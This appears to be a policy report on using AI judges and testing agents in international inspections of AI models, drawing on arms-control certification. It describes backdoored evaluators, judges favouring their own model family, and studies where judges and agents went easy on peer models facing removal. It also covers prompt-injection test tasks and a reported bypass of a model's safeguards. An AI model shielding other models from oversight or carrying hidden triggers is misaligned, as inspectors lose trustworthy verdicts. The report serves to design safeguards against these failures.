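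Testers who do not know a backdoor's trigger are unlikely to guess it. If the trigger were six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 30 billion years. Hashes do not reveal a backdoor that was there from the start, because it is part of the hashed file.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as a neutral third party between organisations that distrust each other. But the design assumes that somebody has already vetted the model and found no backdoors, and rival states would dispute whether the model was free of them.

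An evaluator with a backdoor would be accurate in general but would wrongly clear one country's models. To detect this, the inspectorate could have people, or an evaluator from a rival country, re-mark a random sample of the target model's own answers, since those are the ones that would contain the trigger. It could also have another model reword the answers before the evaluator reads them. This would break up a trigger that is a fixed phrase, but it might change the meaning of the answers, and it would not remove a trigger that depends on their subject. Drawing the evaluator by lot after the state has deposited the target model's hash would stop a developer from preparing its model for a particular evaluator. These precautions would make a backdoor harder to use, but they cannot prove that none exists.

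### Favour for related models

Most experiments on favouritism involve judge models, and many test whether a judge prefers its own answers. *UDA* (2025) had several models judge the same answers to Arena Hard, a set of demanding user requests. Compared with the other judges, some models underrated their own answers by up to 38 per cent and others overrated theirs by up to 90 per cent. On a second dataset the range was narrower, from 21 per cent under to 56 per cent over.

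When a judge scores its own answers higher than a rival's, the gap can reflect both bias and merit, because its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" scores, which stand in for the answers' true quality. For example, if a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and a rival's 6, while the gold scores are 7.5 and 6, then half a point of the two-point gap is bias and the rest is a difference in quality.

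*Play Favorites* (2025) controlled statistically for answer quality and still found that the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. Claude and GPT judges also tended to favour other models from their own families. Family bias matters more here because an inspectorate can easily avoid letting a model mark itself, but a large developer may have dozens of related models in use.

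All of those judges are now old. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a newer panel design in which no judge scores its own output, so any remaining preference must be for other models in the judge's family. It also records how probable each judge finds the text it is marking, to see whether familiarity explains the preference. It cites earlier work that found judges favour models that function similarly to themselves. If so, checking the developer's name is not enough, because a company that trained its model on a foreign rival's outputs could produce one that functions similarly to the rival's.

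Hiding the developer's name may even strengthen an evaluator's preference for its own answers. *UDA* cites earlier evidence that large models favour their own answers more when the answers are anonymous than when they carry real names, while smaller models do the opposite. Detailed marking schemes do not eliminate bias either. *Who Judges Matters* cites work from 2026 that found evaluators favouring models from their own family even when they used such schemes.

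Newer judges have not become much harder to sway by other means either. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests that altered an answer or its presentation, and counts how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would produce. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, against 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the test on sentiment, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol changed 38 and GPT-4o changed 30. A developer who knew which judge to expect could train a target model to write in the style that judge rewards.

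The inspectorate could test evaluators for favouritism towards their own model family by having experts mark a set of answers from many developers' models, then comparing each evaluator's error rate on related and unrelated models. It should exclude an evaluator from inspections of its own family whatever the result. It could also prefer tasks whose outcome software can check, such as whether the target model obtained a particular file, because these depend less on a judge's opinion. A testing agent could still favour a related model by ending its attempts too early, and studies of judges do not measure that.

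### Leniency towards any model under test

Evaluators might also judge a target more leniently because of what could happen to it. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three judge models that their verdicts could lead to the assessed model's retraining, decommissioning or deployment. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges flagged either the same number of unsafe answers as before or, more often, fewer. Reductions in the number flagged ranged from 6.9 to 29.6 per cent. The statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the result because it treated the 72 comparisons as independent, although the same three judges recur throughout.

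The prospect of deployment also made the judges more lenient, although the researchers had expected it to make them stricter. Perhaps any mention of consequences makes a judge hesitate to flag an answer, in which case the judges were not necessarily protecting a fellow model.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication of earlier experiments, tested protection more directly. In one scenario, an agent had to score 20 outputs from another agent, all together bad enough to fail, knowing that a low total would lead to the other agent's removal. Across five models, agents favoured their peers in their evaluations, and more so when the record showed good past cooperation. The researchers confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size, and one model's results differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

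A later version of the experiment replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Agents protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a loyalty specific to AI systems. The finding would matter diplomatically, because general leniency does not favour one country over another, but such leniency would still cause an inspectorate to miss dangerous models.

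Guarding against leniency takes fairly little effort. The inspectorate can leave the consequences of a verdict out of the evaluator's instructions, although a capable evaluator may guess them. It can also wipe the evaluator's memory between inspections, which is already useful for secrecy and would stop a history of cooperation from building up. To check whether leniency persists, it can give the evaluator the same failing answers with and without a description of the consequences.

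### Leakage of what the evaluator learns

An evaluator with deep access to a target model could uncover details of its training and weak points in its safeguards. The simplest way for this information to leak is through the evaluator's supplier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse. An inspectorate that used such a model through the supplier's service would leave a copy of its inspection data with a foreign company.

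Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, propose putting the model in a closed environment instead. Both sides agree on the model, its instructions, what it may read and what it may output. In their example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database, and can output only "YES" or "NO".

Shumailov and colleagues set out three conditions for trusting an AI model. It must be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. The parties must be able to verify which model and instructions ran and where information flowed. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. They say that all three conditions are only partly achievable today.

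Restricting the output limits what even a dishonest evaluator can reveal. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so smuggling out a 256-bit encryption key would take 256 answers. A report of a few pages could conceal the whole key. But a bare "YES" gives an accused state nothing to rebut and other states little reason to believe it.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working version. They wanted it to do the task correctly, keep information secret, remain useful for other work, prove what it had done, run efficiently and serve several parties. The signed record from the protected hardware covers the model's weights, instructions, inputs and output. It also includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old record as new. The model pads every answer to the same length because the time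 it takes to write an answer can reveal something about its content.

Duddu and He tested the system on three small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a question-answering task, hostile questions made two of the unprotected models disclose sensitive text every time, and the third 57 per cent of the time. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added a filter that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. After that, hostile and indirect questions succeeded in 1 to 5 per cent of cases.

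Duddu and He call this negligible, which may be fair for personal data in ordinary documents, but in an inspection with 1,000 free-text outputs it could mean 10 to 50 disclosures. The figures for paraphrased secrets also warrant some caution. To avoid bias, the researchers chose a filter from a different company's model family, Qwen, but they used the same Qwen model to judge whether paraphrased secrets had got through, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the filter.

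Signs of a leak would include network traffic leaving the room, data left in memory after a reset, or planted secrets appearing in the evaluator's output. Before an inspection, the inspected state could hide made-up secrets in test material and have its own experts try to extract them from the evaluator. Running the evaluator on local machines with no outside connection would keep the model's supplier from receiving a copy of the inspected material. Shumailov and colleagues note that chips such as Nvidia's H100 cannot guarantee that no data remains from earlier use, so operators may have to switch the power off and on between uses. Both sides could at least watch the operators do this.

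### Withdrawal: the Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

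Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed that this was serious and reported that, in its own tests, every other model, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and releases for these and future models. Customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

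An inspectorate that relied on Fable 5 would have lost its evaluator overnight. Its staff would come from many countries, so most of them would have fallen under the order even if Anthropic could have checked users' nationalities. Another American supplier would not have been a safe backup either. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that, in the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. If the United States were the inspected state, it could also halt its own inspection.

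Restoring access would not have fully solved the problem, because the product had changed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. When a filter blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. An evaluator that plans computer-security tests would probably trigger the filters often. Part of the inspection would then have run on a different model, and results from before and after the suspension would not be comparable.

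The inspectorate would easily notice losing access to a remote model, but a quiet change to the model is harder to detect. To catch one, the inspectorate would have to repeat a fixed set of questions regularly and watch for shifts in the answers. Holding the model's weights is a better precaution. TechCentral, a South African news site, points out that no authority can recall or pause a model once its weights are public. A company could also deposit private weights with the inspectorate under an agreement that its government has approved, although that government might still block later versions. Either way, the inspectorate would need a second, already tested evaluator from a different jurisdiction.

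### Three judges, and what they share

A panel seems to deal with several of these risks at once, because no single maker controls the verdict. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges each mark 1,000 answers as safe or dangerous, each judge is wrong on 100 of them, and the majority decides. If the errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong about an answer is:

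3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The first term is the chance that exactly two judges are wrong, and the second is the chance that all three are. The panel therefore makes 28 errors for every 100 that a single judge makes.

Suppose three judges each make 100 errors on 1,000 answers, and 50 of those answers mislead all three, perhaps because the judges learned from similar data. The majority is then wrong on those 50. On the other 950, independent mistakes produce about 8 more wrong majorities, for a total of about 58. These numbers are illustrative.

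| Answers that mislead all three judges | Errors by each judge | Errors by the majority | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 28 | 1 in 730 |
| 50 | 100 | 58 | 1 in 17 |
| 80 | 100 | 81 | 1 in 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 10 |

The last column is more worrying, because people naturally trust a unanimous panel. That trust would be justified if the errors were independent, but with 50 shared errors a unanimous verdict is wrong about 43 times as often.

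Studies that use a panel of AI judges usually report how often the judges agree. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used judges from Xiaomi, Mistral and DeepSeek to decide whether models had refused tasks, and took the majority vote. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the judges scored about 0.98 for refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 for added warnings. The researchers dropped a measure of whether models had sanitised the content because the judges could not score it consistently. Refusals are easy to recognise, so the judges were probably right when they agreed on them. But judges can also agree when they are all wrong, so an inspectorate would need to test them on answers with known verdicts and count how often they fail on the same ones.

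One compromised judge can also make a panel of three less reliable than a single uncompromised judge. If one of the three clears everything and the others independently miss 10 per cent of dangerous answers, the majority will wrongly clear 19 per cent, almost twice the rate of one uncompromised judge. Requiring a unanimous vote to clear an answer would cut that to 1 per cent. However, if uncompromised judges also independently raise false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless answers, three of them under this rule would send 271 of every 1,000 harmless answers to people for review.

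### Comparing the options

| Evaluator | Hidden behaviour | Favouritism | Leakage | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commercial model, on its maker's service | Outsiders cannot examine the weights | Excluded from inspecting its own family | The supplier may keep a copy | The supplier or its government can cut access |
| Open-weight model, run locally | Anyone can examine the weights, but may still miss a backdoor | Excluded from inspecting its own family | The inspectorate controls the machines | Nobody can recall it |
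| Model trained by the inspectorate | Member states can watch the training | Depends on the data and any model it starts from | The inspectorate controls the machines | The inspectorate owns it |
| Panel from several countries, run locally | One maker cannot decide a verdict alone | Biases may cancel out, unless the judges share them | More models have access to secrets | The other judges can continue |

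Commercial models may be the most capable, which matters because using an evaluator much weaker than its target also creates problems. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that fully verifying what runs inside protected hardware requires the parties to share the model and the code around it, which in practice restricts them to open models. A commercial developer would have to disclose both to the parties or ask rival states to trust it without full verification.

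If the evaluator's weights are open, the inspected developer can download the model and practise in private until it finds answers that fool the evaluator. If both sides have also agreed on the exact instructions, as Shumailov and colleagues recommend, the developer can rehearse the whole test. The parties could instead approve a large pool of models and instructions and draw from it on the day of the test.

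Training its own model would give the inspectorate the most control, but it may struggle to afford the engineers and computing. Starting from an existing open-weight model would be cheaper, but the inspectorate would inherit whatever the model's maker had put into it. Models with public training records partly address this problem. For example, the developer of OLMo-3-7B publishes versions from successive stages of training, so outsiders can see when a behaviour appeared. However, the model is small and probably could not plan a demanding inspection.

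For an agreement that included both the United States and China, a panel of open-weight models run on local machines looks like the most defensible starting point. Each side could nominate one judge and veto candidates for the third, and people would review split votes and a sample of unanimous ones. The judges' nationality would need as much attention as their accuracy. The panel from Xiaomi, Mistral and DeepSeek was adequate for studying refusals, but two of its three judges came from China, which would have given that country a majority.

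## Certifying the testing software for both inspectors and inspected states

An inspection tool combines an evaluator model with ordinary software that sends questions to the target model, gives the testing agent its tools, records what happens and computes a score. Both the inspectorate and the inspected state have to approve all of this before it runs in the state's data centre. The inspectorate fears that somebody has altered the tool so that a dangerous model passes, while the inspected state fears that the tool will copy the state's model weights or gather secrets that the agreement does not cover.

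Arms-control engineers treat certification and authentication as separate checks. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz, of the American nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia, defines certification as the process by which the host of an inspection gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facilities and will reveal nothing outside the agreement. Authentication is the process by which the inspecting side gains confidence that the equipment is correct and complete, and that nobody has tampered with it to give a false impression of compliance. Brotz says both processes test whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

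### Why both sides want the last look

The checks conflict because each side's private examination undermines the other's trust in the equipment. Suppose the host's engineers spend a week examining an instrument and approve it. If the inspectors then take it away to examine it privately, they could hide a transmitter in it, so the host will want to check it again. After that, the inspectors can no longer be sure that its measurements are correct. Brotz's rule is that equipment counts as supplied by whoever last had sole control of it, even if it is a standard commercial product. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that both parties will insist on having the last private inspection, but only one can have it.

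Secrecy makes certification harder. To measure a warhead without revealing its design, engineers put the detector behind an information barrier, which releases only an agreed fact, such as whether the amount of plutonium exceeds a threshold. The barrier also stops inspectors from seeing whether the detector works. An AI test that runs on a sealed machine and reports only pass or fail has the same drawback. Trying the instrument on known samples helps, but it may miss a hidden feature that stays inactive until triggered, as a backdoor in an AI model does.

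MacArthur and his colleagues, who work at the Los Alamos laboratory, propose a way for both sides to gain confidence in an instrument. The two sides design it together, and each keeps an identical reference copy. Neither may include a "black box", meaning any part that the other does not fully understand. The host then certifies several copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and pull apart. The spares go into storage under a joint seal. Both sides then test the chosen copy on site and use it. The host has the last private look at every copy, but at that point it does not know which one the inspectors will use.

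Suppose a dishonest host certifies ten copies after doctoring two of them, and the inspectors choose one to use and three to take apart. The host succeeds only if the inspectors use a doctored copy and take apart three clean ones. The chance of that is 2/10 × 56/84, or about 13 per cent, and doctoring more copies or fewer would lower it. The chance that the inspectors take apart at least one doctored copy is 53 per cent. These figures assume that the inspectors recognise tampering in any doctored copy they take apart, and that nobody swaps the copies in transit.

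MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood" and that it can become cumbersome and expensive. They also leave out the case that would worry an AI inspectorate most, a party that is not committed to the agreement. They rely partly on reciprocity, expecting that a host will not exploit its position too far if it will be the inspector next time. That restraint would be weaker under an agreement with many members, since most have no frontier models to inspect. American working groups took up the problem in 1999 and 2000. Giving both sides the same level of assurance was still a challenge almost twenty years later, according to *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Tolk and Benz, 2018).

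### How the IAEA shares equipment

The warhead procedures exist mostly as designs, but the IAEA has long shared equipment with the organisations it inspects. Its standard agreement requires it to make full use of a state's own accounting system and to avoid unnecessary duplication. Large automated plants also need expensive instruments in places where a second set would be impractical.

In the European Union, the IAEA also works alongside a second inspectorate, Euratom. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the Euratom treaty took effect in 1958, twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Euratom's members transferred their authority over these checks to the Commission. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union*, IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's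 inspectors at some plants and joined them in a single team at others. The European Commission says both bodies also use technology from its Joint Research Centre.

Sharing saves money and spares staff some exposure to radiation, but anybody who tampers with a shared instrument deceives everyone who relies on it. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, set out how the IAEA guards against this:

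- The head of the safeguards department approves each arrangement, after an analysis of how somebody could defeat the instrument in the place where it will operate.
- The instrument stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the partner may not open it unless the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.
- The partner does not see the measurements until the operator has declared its own figures. Otherwise the operator could adjust its declaration to exploit the instrument's known errors.

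Partners often ask why the IAEA does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would let partners alter the data, so the IAEA must treat a partner as a potential adversary unless its director general orders otherwise. This rule would be awkward for AI, because an inspectorate that borrowed the British institute's testing software would have to treat Britain as a potential adversary.

The IAEA also assumes that an adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, has a copy to practise on and can counterfeit the casing. Security therefore cannot depend on hiding the design. This supports publishing the source code of AI testing tools, since an inspectorate that makes the same assumption gives up little security by doing so.

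When the operator's own instrument is the only practical source of data, the IAEA can copy the signal. Sandia built a device that sits on the cable as close as possible to the operator's sensor and sends the inspectorate an authenticated, byte-for-byte copy of the readings. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) reports a field test at Springfields, a British nuclear site. An AI inspectorate could similarly sign the target model's answers as they leave the model, before any of the inspected state's software can edit them.

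### The same steps in software

Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that all parties can inspect code down to the byte. In this respect, software is easier to share than a radiation detector. Joint design therefore consists of a shared specification and published source code that both sides' engineers read.

A compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that a computer runs, and whoever does the compiling could secretly add code. A reproducible build makes this detectable, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, and so the same hash. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that one honest person can expose a substitute by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch. On the day of the test, a trusted execution environment signs a hash of the software it has loaded, and both sides compare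 it with the approved hash.

This largely settles the dispute over which side examines the machine last. The inspected state can keep the machine in its own building and examine it for as long as it likes, because the inspectors can check the software after the state has finished. The inspectors still have to trust the chip that signs the hash.

Checking a hash is what Brotz calls an exact comparison, and it shows only that the loaded program is identical to a trusted copy. Somebody first has to make a functional comparison, checking that the source code does everything in the specification and nothing more, and people make mistakes at this. Brotz suggests testing a comparison method on both faithful and deliberately altered versions, with one organisation making the alterations and another looking for them. An inspectorate could test its reviewers this way, and accept a team's approval only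 if the team has found a fixed share of the faults that a rival team planted.

Choosing at random among copies of the software with the same hash adds nothing, because the copies are identical. The machines that run it can still differ. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) say in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* that complex components are harder for inspectors to authenticate, and that processors are likely to be the most complex. Baker and colleagues list confirming that a finished chip matches its published design as an unsolved problem. The inspectorate would therefore choose the server at random and take others to its own laboratory, as MacArthur's inspectors would with detectors.

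Physical seals would still protect the servers. The closest equivalent for the software is a signed hash, but it describes the program only at the moment of loading. Trask, Messing and their co-authors explain that an administrator who could log in afterwards could change the program without changing the hash that the parties had already checked. The approved system must therefore have no remote login. To re-inspect it later, the inspectors can restart the machine and compare the hash again, and keep a signed log of the period between checks.

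Patches are the likeliest source of dispute, because every patch changes the hash and cancels the approval. An inspected state is unlikely to let the inspectorate install patches alone, as the IAEA does, since an update is an easy way to bring in a program that steals secrets. A workable procedure might have the following steps:

1. Either side reports a fault and proposes a change to the published source.
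2. Both sides review the lines that have changed and anything that depends on them.
3. Each side builds the new version separately, and they compare hashes.
4. They run the old and new versions on a fixed set of recorded answers and explain any change in the scores.
5. Both sign the new hash and withdraw the old one.

If a fault in the tool is urgent, the parties should stop using the tool until they have fixed it together, even if that delays an inspection. Letting one party make emergency changes alone would give it the sole control that the arrangement exists to prevent.

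### What does not carry over

An evaluator model cannot go through this procedure in full, because nobody can read its weights line by line and say what the model will do with a given answer. The parties can make the exact comparison by checking that the weights are the ones they agreed on, but they have no dependable way to make the functional comparison. A strict ban on black boxes would exclude every current evaluator model, since even its developer does not fully understand it.

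Authentication is much harder than certification. Running a neural network is arithmetic, and only the code around it can open a network connection or copy a file. Engineers can read that code, so an inspected state could become fairly confident that an evaluator will not leak the state's secrets, provided the parties also restrict what the evaluator may write in its report. The inspectorate cannot confirm in a similar way that the evaluator judges correctly, so it has to rely on samples, rival evaluators and human review. It is therefore best to treat an approved set of weights as fixed and contained, but its verdicts as evidence that still needs checking.

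Unlike older equipment, testing agents write new programs during the test, so the parties cannot approve those programs in advance. They can instead approve the limits within which the programs run, including the machines they may reach, the functions they may call and the amount of data that may leave. The inspectorate would also record each program for later review. This gives weaker assurance than approving the code itself, and it depends on the limits having no gaps, which some of the best-equipped testers failed to achieve in 2026.

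### A trial with stand-ins for the secrets

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working on confidential data, tried joint approval with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes who contributed what.

| Participant | Brought to the test | Could inspect | Was not supposed to see |
|---|---|---|---|
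| Anthropic | GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own | The test code, the rules for using it, the log and the signed record of the software | The British institute's questions |
| The British institute | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of secret questions | The same | The model's weights |
| The researcher who ran the test | The test code | Made-up versions of the model and the data, and the model's full architecture | The real weights and questions |
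| Microsoft | A rented server with protected chips | The signed record, which its service verified | The data inside the server |

The researcher wrote the test using the made-up versions. Both organisations then read the code, checked the signed record of the server's software if they wished, and signed their approval. The weights and questions travelled over encrypted connections to the server only after both had signed. The server then ran the test, delivered the result to the researcher and shut down. With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes, including little more than one minute of machine time.

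The trial showed that two organisations can approve a computation together without handing their files to each other. The participants used public material and had nothing to lose, and no attacker took part, so the trial did not show that the arrangement could protect a real secret. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally hide. The trial did not address large models, which run on many chips at once. The timing of messages between those chips might reveal information.

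Harack nevertheless writes that the approach "could be applied at scale today". That seems too generous an assessment of the 2024 trial, although he adds that he would not rely on such chips against a great power. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial fell short of the central milestone of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

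Google's 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did reach that milestone. It also addressed the problem that each side's code may be secret. A developer can black out parts of its code, and software then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the machine. This assures anyone reading the code that the hidden parts cannot leak the questions, without revealing how the model works.

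In practice, Google could not do this for everything, because removing its proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. The outside evaluators therefore could not inspect all the code, which AVERI, the non-profit research institute that ran one of the tests, knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of Google's operating system, because each build requires a private signing key. Google's own service signed and verified the record of what had run. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits in their 2026 paper. AVERI could reasonably accept them from a company that had volunteered for the test, but a rival government would have to trust Google on the points it most wanted to verify. The work continues in the United States, where CAISI, the government's testing centre, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined.

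### Open tools and secret questions

Before it certifies the software, an inspected state will want to read everything that enters its data centre. But if it can read the test questions, it can train its model to pass the test. Harack adds that some questions are dangerous in themselves, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain such knowledge. One compromise is to publish the software and hide the questions, but the state would then have to let in material it has not read, and might suspect that some questions are meant to extract trade secrets.

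The inspectorate could ease that suspicion by publishing the test's subjects, format, marking rules and some example questions, and keeping the rest secret. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. Examples help with this, but the inspectorate chooses them, so they are poor evidence about the questions it withholds.

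Sealing the questions prevents anyone from changing them unnoticed after seeing the answers. Before the test, the inspectorate deposits a hash of the full question set. If the state later disputes the result, arbitrators open the set, recompute the hash and compare it with the deposited one. The inspectorate should add a long random string to the set before hashing it, because otherwise a state could hash its own guesses and look for a match. A seal doesn't show that the questions were fair or within the agreement, and it doesn't guard against a model having already processed them. AVERI's test of the Gemini model used questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

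Destroying a test set after one use limits the damage from a leak, which makes it attractive for questions about weapons. However, the inspectorate would have to write new questions for every inspection, and scores from different sets are harder to compare. Destruction also removes the evidence an accused state would need to appeal. The inspectorate could keep one sealed copy until the appeal deadline has passed, then destroy it in front of both sides.

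These options work better together, and the random selection that MacArthur and his colleagues proposed for detectors would also work well for test questions. Suppose the inspectorate seals 500 questions, and the inspected state then draws 50 at random, reads them in full and objects to any that go beyond the agreement. The inspectorate removes those 50 from the test and runs the other 450 without showing them to the state. If 50 of the original 500 were improper, the chance that the state would draw none of them is about 0.4 per cent. If only five were improper, the chance would be 59 per cent. Sampling would therefore protect the state against a test set with many questions meant for spying, but against a few well-chosen ones the state would have to rely on the limits on what leaves the room.

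## Writing a test protocol that other parties can repeat

Two parties can run the same certified software on the same model and still report different scores, because the software does not fix how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work or how a judge model marks the outcome. The parties have to agree on these choices beforehand in a test protocol. A testing agent makes the protocol harder to write, because the inspectorate would use the agent for its ability to change the test while running it. The most direct evidence on which choices matter comes from a group of government institutes that tested AI agents together in 2025.

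### One test from start to finish

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a working example of a testing agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, Petri's first tests covered 14 leading models and found deception and other problems. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and reports that the British institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator, so that the rest of the industry would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs has since updated it to version 3.0.9.

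Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the working cycle with a test of whether a model will encourage a user who is at the start of a manic episode:

1. A person gives the testing agent a short instruction containing the question. Here, the agent is to play the user and see whether the target model supports irrational plans.
2. The agent designs a scenario. It writes the target's background instructions, invents any tools the target may call, and composes an opening message. The user has been awake for two days and wants to empty his savings tonight and drive to Nevada.
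3. The target replies. The agent reads the reply and writes the next message, or makes up the result of a tool call. By default this can go on for 30 turns.
4. If the target urges the user to talk to somebody first, the agent can roll the conversation back and try a milder request, such as help with a spontaneous road trip. The target has no memory of the abandoned branch, but the agent does.
5. A judge model reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches. It scores the target from 1 to 10 on each of a list of behaviours and cites the messages that support each score.
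6. A person reads the scores and writes the next instruction.

The judge also scores the test itself, including whether the agent carried out a valid scenario and whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises users to look at these scores first. If the agent did not portray the manic user convincingly, a good score for the target is not evidence that it responds well to such users.

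In Petri, the judge scores a conversation only after it has ended, so the agent adapts to the target's replies but not to the judge's scores. An inspectorate could automate the sixth step by feeding the scores back to the agent, but any error by the judge would then also affect the choice of later tests.

Petri is suited to testing how a model tends to behave. Because the agent makes up the tool results, a target that "attacks" a network in Petri shows that it will attempt an attack, but not whether the attack would succeed. Testing that ability requires working computers for the model to attack.

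Petri runs on Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluation in *Inspect* has a dataset of tasks with their answers or marking guidance, one or more "solvers" that set out how the model works on the tasks, and a scorer. A solver can be a single question or a full harness with tools. Inspect can isolate the code that a model writes, saves a log by default, and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. If two states use the same framework, they can exchange a test as a set of files instead of a written description that each has to program for itself.

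Parties repeating a test would have to agree on the software version, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), dated 26 September, was the 93rd release of the year, or about one every three days. Some updates change what the results include. Since version 3.0.6 of Petri, for example, a run no longer crashes when a judge refuses to score a transcript, and the software saves the transcript without a score. Two parties using versions from before and after that change could average different sets of runs without noticing.

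### The joint exercises

The institutes that tested agents together belong to an international network founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that in December 2025 the network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and that Britain became its coordinator.

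The first two joint testing exercises took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The Paris exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). It used only one judge model, and the people checking the judge's verdicts asked not to see them before giving their own. The third exercise therefore used two judges and kept their verdicts on a separate sheet.

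That third exercise, on agents, appears to be the latest. The network published the first results in Vancouver in July 2025, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States is not on the list, although the exercise used software from its testing centre, CAISI. The participants were friendly governments that wanted to learn from one another, so the exercise shows which technical choices cause disagreement but not how rivals would argue about them.

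**Fraud and leaks of sensitive information.** Singapore led this strand. The institutes tested two unnamed target models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B), on 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks explicitly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made a harmless request but required the agent to read a file or web page that contained a malicious instruction. In the rest, the agent could cause harm by being careless. For example, one task asked it to post some tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

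Two judge models and people fluent in the language marked each transcript. The people found that Model A behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14 to 35 per cent. The closed judge model disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the open one on 23 to 41 per cent. The judge models were usually more lenient than the people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. In a typical disagreement, an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The people failed it because it had started, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished.

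The wording of the judges' instructions mattered too. The first version listed only ways to fail, and judges marked some successful runs as failures. The organisers therefore rewrote the instructions to define both passes and failures.

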